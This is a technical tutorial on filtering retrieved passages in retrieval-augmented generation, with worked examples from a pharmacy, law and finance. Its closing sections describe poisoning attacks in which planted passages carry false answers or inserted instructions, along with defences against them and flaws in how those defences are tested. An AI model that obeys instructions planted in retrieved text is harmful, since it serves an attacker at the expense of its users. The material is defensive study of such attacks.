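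When a user asks a question, CoRM-RAG grades 100 passages and compares their scores with a threshold. If no passage reaches the threshold, the system refuses to answer for lack of reliable evidence. Otherwise, it sends the generator only the passages that reach the threshold, up to a maximum number. With a threshold of 0.8 and scores of 0.91, 0.84 and 0.62, the generator would receive two passages. If the best score were 0.74, the system would refuse to answer.

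Liu and colleagues tested CoRM-RAG's grader on 3,610 rewritten questions. When the system had to answer all of them, it got 52.6% right, compared with 40.9% for a standard cross-encoder and 48.0% for one trained on the same misleading questions with simple yes-or-no labels. On the neutral versions, the cross-encoder trained on misleading questions did slightly better than CoRM-RAG (54.3% against 53.9%), so CoRM-RAG helps mainly when users' questions contain false beliefs or distractions.

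Refusing the least certain questions raised accuracy further. The effect per 100 misleading questions follows from the published percentages:

| Questions refused | Accuracy on the rest | Right answers given | Wrong answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.6% | 52.6 | 47.4 |
| 20 | 62.0% | 49.6 | 30.4 |
| 50 | 78.0% | 39.0 | 11.0 |

The first 20 refusals prevent 17 wrong answers and 3 right ones. The next 30 prevent about 19 wrong answers and almost 11 right ones. Even after refusing half the questions, the system gets more than a fifth of its answers wrong, which is too many for dosing advice. Liu and colleagues suggest a threshold of about 0.8 for medicine, but they trained the grader on general-knowledge questions, so a builder would have to check that a score of 0.8 means the same thing on medical questions.

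### How much filtering improves medical answers

Kim and colleagues tested their filter together with query reformulation. The model first answers the question from memory, with its reasoning, and the system uses that text as the search query. The filter then reads the top 256 passages and passes on the highest-ranked ones it accepts, up to 32. The filter can therefore bring in useful passages from far down the list as well as remove bad ones. If it accepts none, the model answers without passages, whereas CoRM-RAG would refuse.

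On 2,374 exam-style questions, the combination beat plain retrieval for all nine models:

| Model | No retrieval | Plain retrieval | Reformulation and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.2% | 69.9% | 73.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 71.4% | 70.3% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.1% | 70.7% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% |
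| gpt-oss-120b | 76.3% | 75.6% | 77.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% |

Plain retrieval lowered the scores of the two strongest models, and the combination recovered only part of that loss. Kim and colleagues found similar results when they tested four models on 1,278 published clinical cases from the *JAMA* medical journals. The combination beat plain retrieval by 4.0 to 5.3 points, but GPT-5.4 still scored one point higher without retrieval.

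The test on 2,019 dermatology records included only the two Llama models because patient data had to stay within the hospital system. Compared with no retrieval, the combination raised the accuracy of the first diagnosis by 10.5 percentage points for the smaller model and 5.3 for the larger one. Plain retrieval alone raised the smaller model's accuracy by 8.2 points.

The filter was responsible for less than half of the improvement over plain retrieval on the exam questions:

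| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 56.0% | 66.7% |
| Filter only | 57.8% | 67.0% |
| Reformulation only | 58.7% | 68.4% |
| Both | 60.5% | 68.6% |

The filter added 1.8 points for the smaller model, with or without reformulation, but only 0.2 or 0.3 for the larger one, which could be due to chance. Reformulation added more for both models, probably because a filter can't supply evidence that the search never found. Kim and colleagues did not separate the effects of the two methods for the other models.

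Reformulation is risky because a wrong first guess misdirects the search. In one child's case, the model's first guess was parvovirus infection, so the search returned passages about parvovirus and missed the evidence for the correct diagnosis, ehrlichiosis. Even with the filter, 36.3% of the passages Llama-3.1-8B cited in 27 expert-checked *JAMA* cases were irrelevant, down from 51.0% with plain retrieval.

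### What filtering loses

Grading passages one at a time can remove evidence that is useful only in combination. One of the question sets used by Yoran and colleagues asks where the father of Isabella of Bourbon died. Suppose the search returns these two passages:

- Isabella of Bourbon was a daughter of Charles I, Duke of Bourbon.
- Charles I, Duke of Bourbon, died at Moulins.

The answer requires both passages, but the second doesn't mention Isabella, so a grader given only that passage and the question cannot determine that it is relevant. A grader that matches names is especially likely to reject it.

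If an answer needs two passages and a grader keeps each needed passage 90% of the time, it will keep both only 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), assuming its errors are independent. For an answer that needs three passages, the figure is 73%. A stricter threshold removes more distracting passages but also discards more of the needed ones.

One remedy is to split the question, so that the system first asks who Isabella's father was and then asks where Charles I, Duke of Bourbon, died. Each passage then directly answers the question the grader sees. Yoran and colleagues used this approach, with a separate search for each step. If the first answer is wrong, the second search will be about the wrong person. CoRM-RAG does not yet handle multi-step questions, which Liu and colleagues leave to future work.

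Another remedy is to set rejected passages aside instead of deleting them. If a later check of the remaining passages as a set finds that a fact is missing, the system can grade the rejected passages again for whether they contain that fact.

Builders who can train their generator can also teach it to ignore irrelevant passages. Yoran and colleagues trained Llama-2-13B on up to 1,000 questions per dataset, pairing them with top-ranked, low-ranked and random passages in equal proportions. The trained model beat the entailment filter on all three question sets where they compared the two. When given random passages, it did about as well as a model trained without retrieval. This training reduces the need for a strict filter, but it doesn't teach the model which medical guidance is still in force.

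### Grading the pharmacy's passages

In the pharmacy example, the grader receives the parent's question about a paracetamol dose for a small child and reads the five passages one at a time:

| Passage | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A. Adult paracetamol leaflet | Keep | It gives a paracetamol dose |
| B. Children's ibuprofen leaflet | Remove | Its dose is for another drug |
| C. Withdrawn children's paracetamol guidance | Keep | It gives a dose for the right drug and age group |
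| D. Unsigned upload on children's paracetamol | Keep | It gives a dose for the right drug and age group |
| E. Paracetamol storage instructions | Remove | It contains no dose |

Keeping A is a mistake, because an adult dose does not answer the question. A lenient grader can be expected to make this mistake, especially if the word "adults" appeared only in a heading that was lost when the system split the leaflet into passages. A better grader might remove A, but there would be no reason to remove C or D, since both appear to state exactly what the parent wants to know. A rule like CoRM-RAG's would probably not trigger a refusal either, because C would score well. The three remaining passages each give a paracetamol dose that is wrong for this child. Finding out why requires the patient's age, the date of the guidance and its issuer.

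## Applying the rules of the field: dates, scope, source and risk

After the grader ran, the pharmacy still had an adult leaflet (A), withdrawn guidance (C) and an unsigned upload (D). A and C are genuine documents, and each gives a dose that was right for some patient at some time. Such a passage becomes dangerous when newer guidance has replaced it, when it was written for other patients or another country, when a journal has retracted the study behind it, or when it has lost its warning. These problems are often not visible in the wording, so domain checks rely on facts stored with the document, such as its date and issuer.

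### Accurate text that has lost its warning

Wong, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators*, tested 178 health queries on Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity, two services that write answers from retrieved web pages. Some queries concerned 13 diagnoses that most medical literature regards as disputed. When the query was just the name of the condition, both services always mentioned the dispute. When it was about the condition's symptoms, AI Overviews mentioned the dispute in 56% of answers and Perplexity in 69%, although the sources discussed it. Other queries were about the complications of 28 medical procedures. Only 4% of answers from AI Overviews and 5% from Perplexity gave any figure for how common the complications were. GPT-4o did the labelling and the researchers spot-checked it, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

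One query asked whether to have a double mastectomy for cancer. The answer included a cited statement that many patients choose the operation for personal reasons, such as wanting to keep the cancer from returning. The source made clear that the operation prevents recurrence no better than less invasive surgery, except in high-risk patients with particular mutations. The statement was accurate, but a patient needed to know about that exception.

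Splitting a document can also separate a dose from its warning, and the search may then return only the dose. A builder can solve this by storing the identifier of the required warning with each dosing passage.

### Turning harms into fields

That identifier is an example of a general method for building domain checks:

1. **List the harms with a practitioner.** Ask a pharmacist which passages could be correct and still injure a customer.
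2. **Turn each harm into a field.** Record the field for each document during indexing and copy it to every passage.
3. **Enforce what fixed rules can enforce.** Ordinary software can compare dates, ages and countries, and it gives the same result every time.
4. **Leave the rest to a model or a person.** Some decisions depend on details that no field records.

For the pharmacy, the result might look like this:

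| Harm | Field | Fixed rule | What still needs judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outdated dose | Status, start date, end date | Keep only guidance in force today | Whether new guidance replaces all of the old or only part |
| A dose for someone else | Age range, patient group | Keep only passages that cover this patient | Whether another illness makes the usual dose unsafe |
| Advice for another country | Jurisdiction | Keep only the pharmacy's own country | Whether foreign advice helps when no local advice exists |
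| Advice that no one vouches for | Issuing body | Keep only bodies on an approved list | Which bodies belong on the list |
| A discredited finding | Retraction status | Remove studies that an index marks as retracted | Whether other documents rely on the finding |
| A dose without its warning | Identifier of the warning | Add the warning to the prompt | Which warnings are essential |

*Development of a hybrid artificial intelligence framework for pharmacotherapy optimization* (Rose, Clemens and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar division of labour for hospitals and pharmacies. Fixed rules check doses, contraindications and drug interactions, a language model combines the retrieved evidence with the patient's circumstances, and a clinician makes the decision. The framework records what an interdisciplinary group agreed on, and no trial has yet shown that it makes patients safer.

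The status field may need more than two values. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) lists ways a later legal act can affect an earlier one, including repealing part of it, correcting an error in it and extending its validity. A later act can also repeal an earlier one implicitly, for example by setting new tax brackets without mentioning the old ones. Neither document then contains a sentence about the repeal that software could search for, so someone who knows the field has to record the change.

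The fields take less work to fill in when an official register exists. The French government's legal database supplies every version of a tax article with its start date, end date and status. Germany has no authoritative public database of past versions in machine-readable form, so researchers there had to use a private website.

### When a field is empty

An empty field is most dangerous when the software treats it as a pass. A rule that removes passages marked "withdrawn" will keep a passage with no status, while a rule that keeps only passages marked "in force" will remove it. Both rules give the same results when every passage is correctly labelled, so a builder who tests only on complete records won't notice the difference.

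*Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), which concerns legal retrieval, advises against letting a system silently infer that a rule has changed. The system should rely on an authoritative record or flag the case for a person. In the pharmacy, a pharmacist should fill in any empty status, population or issuer field in a dosing passage before the system uses the passage in an answer. This will cause false refusals at first, especially in an old collection whose owner never recorded dates. Requiring fewer fields for low-risk text, such as opening hours, reduces these refusals.

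When a fact about the customer is missing, the assistant should ask for it. For example, if a parent writes "small child" and the dose depends on age, refusing to answer would be premature, and guessing the age would defeat the population check.

### Selecting the law in force on a given date

Law provides the clearest evidence for date fields because its documents change in place. Article 219 of the French tax code set the standard corporate tax rate at 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022. The article number stayed the same and the wording barely changed, so similarity can't reliably choose the version. A fixed rule can, by keeping the version for which

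$$\text{start date}\le t<\text{end date}$$

where *t* is the date that matters for the question and a version still in force has no end date.

*Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) tested date-aware search on 209 questions about French tax law as it stood on specified dates. An answer counted as correct only if it gave both the right article and the right value. Average accuracy across eleven models was 3.0% without retrieval and 2.7% with retrieval from a collection that contained only current law. It rose to 98.3% when the collection contained all versions of the law and the search took the date into account.

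The test's design explains part of the contrast. Cymbler and colleagues kept only questions that every model had failed from memory, and for all but one of them the current text did not contain the answer. The 2.7% is therefore not an estimate of accuracy on ordinary tax questions. The search was also easier because 84% of the questions named the right article. The test does show that a system can choose the right version of the text once the dates are in the index.

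*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) reports a less one-sided test with 312 questions on German statutes. In one question, an auditor's negligence in March 2020 costs a company €1.2 million. The legal limit on the auditor's liability was €1 million then and is €1.5 million now, so a system that uses the newest text will wrongly answer that the company can recover the full amount.

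Their system extracts the date of the events from the question, removes every version that was not valid then, and searches the rest by similarity. The table shows how often each model reached the correct legal outcome on the 113 questions that required an older version of a single provision:

| Model | From memory | With web search | With the date filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 49.6% | 46.9% | 72.6% |
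| Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.4% | 63.7% | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 37.2% | 39.8% | 50.4% |

Many of the questions have a yes-or-no outcome, so a model can get them right by luck. With the date filter, the legal reasoning was fully correct in only 34% to 53% of answers. A language model scored the answers, but its scores correlated closely (0.85) with a legal expert's on a sample of 192. Part of the gain over answering from memory comes from having the statutes at all. Accuracy fell substantially when Prior and colleagues removed the date filter on a subset of questions, so the filter contributed too.

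Web search did worse on older events than on recent ones, probably because search engines rank new pages higher. Rerankers can have the same bias. Prior and colleagues describe an experiment by Fang and colleagues, who added invented publication dates to passages without changing the content. Language models used as rerankers ranked the passages with newer dates higher. This is a good reason to enforce dates with a fixed rule rather than rely on a model to judge which passages are current.

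The rule still needs the right date. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that the law at the time of the events usually applies, but newer provisions sometimes apply to earlier events, for example to fill a gap or to protect someone's rights better. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) points out that a court judges a doctor's negligence by the medical knowledge available when the doctor acted, so a newer guideline would be the wrong source. A pharmacy answering a customer needs current guidance, but a lawyer investigating an overdose from last year needs the guidance that applied at the time. The fixed rule can compare dates in both cases, but a lawyer has to decide which date counts when an exception might apply.

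*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024) reports the first preregistered evaluation of commercial legal tools. The products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters also hallucinated, between 17% and 33% of the time, although some makers of such tools had advertised retrieval as a way to avoid invented answers. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated more often. These figures are for 2024 products. The French and German studies are newer, but they tested general models with the researchers' own retrieval systems, so they don't show how much the commercial products have improved.

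### Guidelines and retracted studies in medicine

The simplest way to control sources is to put only one trusted document in the collection. *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the German guideline on mouth cancer. Five models answered 50 clinical questions with and without the five best-matching passages from the guideline. An automated judge that did not know which answers had used retrieval found invented or contradictory content in 42% of answers without the guideline and 4% with it. Average accuracy rose by 0.64 points on a five-point scale, mostly because the weaker models improved.

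Vollmer and colleagues relied on the automated judge because the human experts could tell 98.5% of the time which answers had used the guideline, and this may have influenced their ratings. A more basic limit is that the correct answers came from the same March 2021 edition of the guideline. If a newer edition had changed a recommendation, an answer repeating the old one would still have scored as correct. The study therefore supports using a trusted source but can't show whether that source is still current.

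Evidence on outdated medical sources is weaker. In *Contradictions in Context*, Javadi, Mirabi and colleagues (2025) gave five models research abstracts from 1975 to 2025 and asked standard questions about medicines. They measured how many words the answers shared with leaflets from the Australian regulator. Average overlap was about 13% lower with the five most contradictory abstracts than with the five ranked most relevant to the question (they report 18.2%, which doesn't match their table). But it was also about 9% lower with the five least contradictory abstracts. Most of the decline therefore seems to come from using less relevant abstracts, and word overlap is a poor measure of patient safety.

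Their ranking formula also uses a common shortcut, a bonus for newer publications, which can lift a recent abstract above an older one. A bonus based on publication year doesn't distinguish withdrawn guidance from old guidance that still applies, so withdrawn text can still end up in the prompt.

Retraction is easier to check because public indexes record it. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three open models about 161 well-known retracted articles. Given the title and abstract, the models wrongly described 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. They made only 28 false claims of retraction across 34,070 sound articles. A model's output that a paper has not been retracted is therefore almost useless as a check.

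Related papers may not mention a retraction either. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examined a large collection of research papers used for training language models. For 115 of the 145 retracted papers confirmed to be in it (79%), nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Looking papers up in the public index OpenAlex worked far better. Of 400 randomly chosen retracted papers, it contained 397 and marked 392 as retracted. A builder can run this lookup during indexing and repeat it regularly, since a journal may retract a paper years after the pharmacy added it.

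The lookup won't find papers that repeat a retracted result but haven't been retracted themselves. Among the retracted papers found in OpenAlex, 53% had at least one citation from a work published a year or more after their retraction. Some of those citations may be warnings, so the figure doesn't measure how often the error spread. Someone who knows the field needs to review documents that depend heavily on a retracted study.

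### What general safety filters miss in finance

In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Bloomberg, the financial data company, tested whether a general safety classifier could replace this work. They began by listing what could go wrong for three groups: firms that invest money, firms that arrange trades, and companies that supply technology to both. The risks include disclosing confidential information, giving investment advice and helping to manipulate a market. The list also has categories for the rules of a particular country or product, because the same reply can be acceptable from one firm and unlawful from another.

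Staff with backgrounds in finance, security and AI then tried to make several RAG systems misbehave. The systems answered from sources such as news and company filings. At least three trained people labelled most of the resulting 10,400 questions and 7,340 answers, and they judged 5,898 questions and 772 answers unsafe. Gehrmann and colleagues ran four general classifiers on these texts and on 649 ordinary business questions that a filter should allow. They tried each classifier with its standard instructions, then with instructions that described the financial risks:

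| Classifier | Unsafe questions caught (standard → financial) | Unsafe answers caught (standard → financial) | Ordinary questions flagged (standard → financial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% → 2% | 1% → 0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% → 23% | 12% → 13% | 0.2% → 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% → 22% | 11% → 12% | 0.5% → 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% → 35% | 2% → 25% | 0.0% → 32.8% |

With standard instructions, the best classifier missed 78% of the unsafe questions and 88% of the unsafe answers. Almost every classifier missed "Should I buy SPY today?", a plain request for advice about a popular investment fund. None caught a question about how to keep a company's failure to meet environmental and social standards out of a quarterly report. Describing the financial risks helped ShieldGemma most, but it then flagged about a third of the ordinary questions.

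When real violations are rare, even a filter with a low rate of false alarms can block many more legitimate questions than malicious ones. Gehrmann and colleagues give the example of a filter that wrongly flags 1% of safe questions when one question in 10,000 is malicious. It would block about 100 legitimate questions for each malicious one it caught.

The experiment covers questions and answers, so it doesn't directly test checks on passages, and newer classifiers may do better. But the classifiers probably did poorly for the same reason ShieldGemma missed fraud, which is that developers had trained them for other categories of harm. Whether investment advice is allowed depends on who gives it, to whom and under which rules, and a builder has to supply that information. For passages, the builder could add one field for whether the information is public and another for who may see it.

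### Limiting the search to part of the collection

Fields can also narrow the search before it starts. When a customer asks about a dose, a pharmacy could search only its medicine leaflets and leave out staff rotas and supplier contracts. In *When More Documents Hurt RAG*, Subedi, Abdelaty and Sheshappanavar (2026) show how retrieval can get worse as a collection grows. They took 32 questions for a chatbot at the Wyoming Department of Transportation and gradually added other documents. As the collection grew from 54 documents to 1,128, the share of the top ten passages that came from the right documents fell from 75.9% to 28.1%. The share of right documents found fell from 97.5% to 75.0%, even though all of them stayed in the collection.

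Narrowing the search requires a router, a component that decides which part of the collection a question belongs to. With hard scoping, the system searches only that part. With soft scoping, it searches the most promising parts and the whole collection, then merges the lists by giving each passage *d* the score

$$\sum_{\text{lists}}\frac{1}{c+\text{rank}(d)}$$

where *c* is a constant, often 60. A passage ranked first in the narrow search and third in the full search scores 1/61 + 1/63, or about 0.032. A passage ranked first only in the full search scores 1/61, or about 0.016. The merged list favours the chosen part, but a strong passage from elsewhere can still get through if the router was wrong.

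Subedi and colleagues compared the methods on four collections. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Collection | Full search | Hard scoping | Soft scoping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming transport documents | 31.5 | 32.5 | 31.0 |
| Nine mixed sources resembling office files | 78.2 | 56.4 | 82.7 |
| News questions needing several documents | 69.0 | 66.4 | 68.8 |
| Academic subjects | 51.4 | 44.4 | 51.4 |

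Hard scoping can do harm when the router is often wrong. In the office files, the questions never named their source, and the router chose the right one only 33% of the time. Hard scoping lost 21.8 points there, while soft scoping gained 4.5. However, soft scoping also lowered a measure of how well the answers kept to the retrieved text, from 0.77 to 0.69. On the Wyoming documents, neither method made a significant difference to correctness, although in a separate test of the live system, scoping had raised the share of top passages from the right category from 77% to 85%. Better passages don't always lead to better answers. The generators in this comparison had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger models might respond differently.

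Subedi and colleagues recommend limiting the search only when the collection has meaningful divisions, most questions concern a single division, and the router is reliable. If the router is weak or untested, soft scoping is safer.

That advice applies to topics and should not be extended to validity. Soft scoping lets passages from outside the chosen part back in, which helps because the router may have matched a question to the wrong topic. But a document's withdrawn status is a recorded fact, and a withdrawn dose must not come back in. The pharmacy should therefore apply its status rule to every list before merging them, and use soft scoping only to favour one topic over another. If the status rule runs inside the search, withdrawn passages also don't take up any of the five places.

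A date or age rule, like a router, can fail if the system misreads the question. The German system would discard the right statute if it extracted the wrong date.

### The liver test ranges in Google's AI Overviews

In January 2026, Google removed AI Overviews for some searches about liver tests after an investigation by the *Guardian*. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare* reports that the searches included "what is the normal range for liver blood tests". The summaries gave numerical ranges but, according to Business Standard's *Google removes some AI health summaries after wrong advice sparks alarm*, did not explain that normal values depend on age, sex, ethnicity, medication and other illnesses. Someone with liver disease could compare a test result with the wrong range, conclude that they were healthy and put off seeing a doctor.

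A population check would have caught this. Each passage with a normal range would need a field for the people it applies to, and a search that mentions no age or sex would fail the check. The system could then ask for the missing facts or decline to answer for lack of evidence about this patient. If the retrieved page did specify who the range was for and the generator left that out, the system would also need a rule that any answer giving a normal range must state whom it covers.

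Google applied a narrower remedy, removing summaries only for specific phrases, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that the *Guardian* found slightly reworded searches could still produce them. Blocking a phrase leaves the unsuitable passage available when the question is worded differently, whereas a field stored with the passage applies to every wording.

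### Checking the pharmacy's remaining passages

The pharmacy's fixed rules now examine the three passages that the grader kept:

| Passage | Deciding field | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A. Adult paracetamol leaflet | Population: adults | Remove, because the patient is a small child |
| C. Withdrawn children's paracetamol guidance | Status: withdrawn | Remove, because it is no longer in force |
| D. Unsigned upload on children's paracetamol | Issuing body: empty | Hold until a pharmacist identifies the source |

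Neither removal requires a model to judge the text. The rule for A works even though the parent didn't give the child's exact age, because no small child falls within the adult range. If the current children's leaflet were in the collection, the assistant would have to ask for the child's age before choosing a dose from it.

Whether D gets through depends on how the pharmacy's software treats empty fields. If it accepts them, D's wrong dose reaches the generator with nothing to contradict it. If it holds back documents with empty fields, D is stopped, but only because the uploader left the issuer field blank. Anyone who can add a document might also be able to enter a regulator's name as the issuer, and a rule that checks only that field would accept it.

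## Screening for planted passages

Someone trying to change the pharmacy's answers would fill in the issuer field that D's uploader left blank. They would also choose every word of the passage, and they might know how the usual checks work.

### What a planted passage can do

Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, sort attacks on RAG systems by their aim, which may be to make answers wrong, make them biased or extract private text. A check between search and answer mainly has to deal with three effects of planted text:

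- **Wrong answers.** The passage states a falsehood, and the generator repeats it.
- **Inserted instructions.** The passage contains a command to the model. The generator receives its real instructions and the passages as one text, so it may follow the command.
- **Refusals.** The passage makes the system decline a question that it could have answered.

A few planted passages can be enough to change a system's answers. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) added five planted passages for each of 100 questions, taken from earlier published research, to a collection of 2.68 million passages. Without a defence, the system gave the planted answer 79% of the time. This kind of attacker needs permission to add text, for example through a shared wiki or an upload form, but doesn't need access to the retriever or the model.

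### Five kinds of defence

Each kind of defence works only if a particular assumption holds:

| Defence | Assumption | When the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Control who may add documents | The system knows who added each document, and approved contributors are honest | Someone steals an account or abuses their own |
| Look for unusual text | Planted text reads differently from honest text | The planted text is ordinary prose |
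| Compare the passages | The pattern of agreement separates honest passages from planted ones | Planted passages support one another, or honest ones are few |
| Measure each passage's influence | Removing a planted passage changes the answer more than removing an honest one | Two planted passages agree, or one honest passage has a unique fact |
| Answer from each passage separately | Honest passages with the answer outnumber planted ones | The search finds too few honest passages with the answer |

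### Controlling who may add documents

*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes access control among the defences it reviews. Mohanty and colleagues point out that a search library such as FAISS doesn't record who owns a document or who may write to the index, so the builder has to add access control. In the pharmacy, only pharmacists' accounts should be able to publish dosing documents. The software should automatically record which account published each document, and a pharmacist should confirm the issuer.

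Mohanty and colleagues built source labels into a trust score. The label contributes 45% of the score, agreement with the other passages 35%, and the retriever's relevance score 20%. Relevance has the smallest weight because attackers write their passages to match the question. The system drops passages that score below 0.35. A passage from a fully trusted source scores at least 0.45, so the system always keeps it.

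Mohanty and colleagues' experiments don't show that source labels work in practice, because every planted passage carried a label identifying it as planted. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since identifying such passages is the problem the defence is meant to solve.

Access control also can't stop a dishonest insider. Mohanty and colleagues describe earlier research on insiders who change one figure in a genuine document, such as a tax deduction changed from $15,000 to $15,500. The edit hardly changes the passage's vector, with a cosine similarity above 0.999 between the two versions. Comparing the stored figures with the issuer's published copy would reveal the change.

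### Looking for unusual text

A filter can catch crude attacks by looking for signs like repetition, stock phrases or improbable word sequences, but a false statement may not look unusual. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) gives the example of one passage that places Mount Everest between Nepal and Tibet and another that places it in Spain. Both are about the mountain's location, so a retriever has little basis for telling them apart.

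Mohanty and colleagues combined such a filter with the trust score and a vote among three language models. This defence reduced the share of planted answers from 79% to 1% when the attacker did not know about it. When the attacker knew how the text filter worked, all 500 planted passages got past the filter. The later checks did not make up for this, and the system gave the planted answer 62% of the time, compared with 56% with no defence.

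### Comparing passages with one another

*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) treats agreement between passages as a sign of reliability and selects a set of passages that do not contradict one another. *GuardRAG* (2026), by contrast, groups similar passages and removes suspicious groups, because planted passages written for the same purpose tend to resemble one another. Honest passages that repeat the same fact can look equally suspicious, and a single planted passage may not form a group. Both limits matter in a pharmacy, where many documents repeat standard dosing advice.

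Agreement among retrieved passages stops being a sign of reliability once enough of them are planted. Mohanty and colleagues expected this to happen when half the passages were planted, but they measured thresholds of 21%, 25% and 56% on three collections. Two planted passages out of five, or 40%, exceed the threshold for two of those collections. Their own system gave the planted answer to 13% of questions when one passage in five was planted and to 42% when two were.

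### Measuring one passage's influence

Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, test each passage by removing it. The generator first answers from all *k* passages, then answers again *k* times with a different passage missing each time. Passage *i* receives the score

$$A_i=(1-s_i)+0.5\max(0,\Delta H_i)$$

where *s_i* is the cosine similarity between the answers with and without the passage, and Δ*H_i* is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the passage is gone. Suppose removing one passage gives a very different answer (*s* = 0.30) and lowers the uncertainty by 0.2. Its score is 0.70 + 0.10 = 0.80. A passage whose removal changes almost nothing (*s* = 0.95) and doesn't lower the uncertainty scores 0.05. The system discards the passage with the highest score and answers from the rest.

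In a test on Natural Questions, this check reduced the attack's success rate from 10.1% to zero. But each condition ran only once, with 33 to 190 questions open to attack and at most one planted passage among the five retrieved. If two planted passages make the same false claim, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so both look harmless. The check also takes *k* + 1 generator calls for *k* retrieved passages, or six when *k* is 5.

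Kumar and colleagues warn that a legitimate passage can score highly if it contains a unique fact. In the pharmacy, the current leaflet could be the only passage with the right dose. Removing it would then change the answer more than removing any other passage, so the check could discard the document the parent needs.

### Answering from each passage separately

In a plain pipeline, one planted passage can affect how the generator reads all the others. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, prevent this with a method called RobustRAG:

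1. **Separate the passages.** Each passage goes into its own prompt, or into a small group with its neighbours.
2. **Answer from each one.** The model replies "I don't know" if the text contains nothing relevant.
3. **Combine the answers.** A fixed rule limits how much any one passage can contribute.

For multiple-choice questions, the rule can be a majority vote. Suppose the question is which mountain is the highest, the system retrieves five passages, and every honest passage names Everest. The planted ones name Mount Fuji:

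| Planted passages | Votes for Everest | Votes for Fuji | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | Everest |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | Everest |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | Fuji |

The vote is certain to survive *m* planted passages if

$$v_1-v_2>m$$

where *v₁* and *v₂* are the votes that the honest passages give to the leading answer and the runner-up. With one planted passage, the margin is 4 − 0 = 4, which is greater than 1. With three, it is 2 − 0 = 2, which is less than 3. The attacker's skill as a writer makes no difference, because each planted passage adds at most one vote.

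The example optimistically assumes that every honest passage contains the answer. In the medical study by Kim and colleagues, only about a fifth of the retrieved passages were relevant. At that rate, five passages might include one with the answer, and a single planted passage would tie the vote at 1–1. This defence depends on how many honest passages contain the answer, so better retrieval also strengthens it.

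Written answers are harder to count because the same answer can be worded differently, as in "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest". Xiang and colleagues therefore extract keywords from each answer and count each keyword once per answer. The model then writes a final answer from the common keywords, without seeing the passages again. In their short-answer tests, a keyword had to appear in at least a fifth of the answers, with the requirement capped at three answers. If all ten passages produce answers, a keyword needs two mentions, so a word found only in one planted passage is dropped. But "I don't know" replies don't count as answers, so if only five passages produce answers, one mention is enough and the planted word is kept.

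Xiang and colleagues tested the method with ten passages, one of them planted. They could guarantee a correct answer to 69% to 71% of multiple-choice questions, and to 26% to 38% of questions requiring a short written answer, whatever the planted passage contained. These percentages fall as more passages are planted, and reach zero when five of the ten are planted.

RobustRAG did better against actual attacks than its guarantees, which allow for the worst possible passage. Plain RAG gave the attacker's chosen answer to 37–97% of short-answer questions, depending on the model and the attack, while RobustRAG did so for at most 15%. The attacks included false statements and inserted instructions. In most of the question-answering tests, RobustRAG barely changed accuracy when there was no attack. The models tested are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones, though the voting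 arithmetic still applies.

RobustRAG took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as plain RAG. Like a grader that reads one passage at a time, it also does poorly when an answer needs several passages. Xiang and colleagues suggest the same remedy, splitting the question into steps. Grouping passages also helps, but one planted passage can then spoil its whole group.

Asking several models to read the same passages doesn't give the same protection. When Mohanty and colleagues gave models from three organisations a shared set dominated by planted passages, the models' agreement reached 0.96, but about 99% of their answers were wrong. Such agreement shows only that the passages are consistent with each other, not that they are true.

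### Why good test results can hide a failed filter

Many filters for planted passages have near-perfect published results. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) examined 21 published evaluations of defences. They showed that in eight, the planted passages shared a cue left by the way the original attack software had assembled them. In five others, a different cue distinguished the planted passages. A filter can do very well on such a test by recognising the cue, even if it can't recognise hostile content at all.

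Twelve of the evaluations gave no false-positive rate (the share of honest passages removed) at the threshold used. Without that rate, a low miss rate means little. One filter that Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt missed only 0.9% of planted passages in a financial collection but also removed 66.5% of the honest ones. Even at a false-positive rate of 5%, a set of five honest passages will lose at least one 23% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵) if errors are independent.

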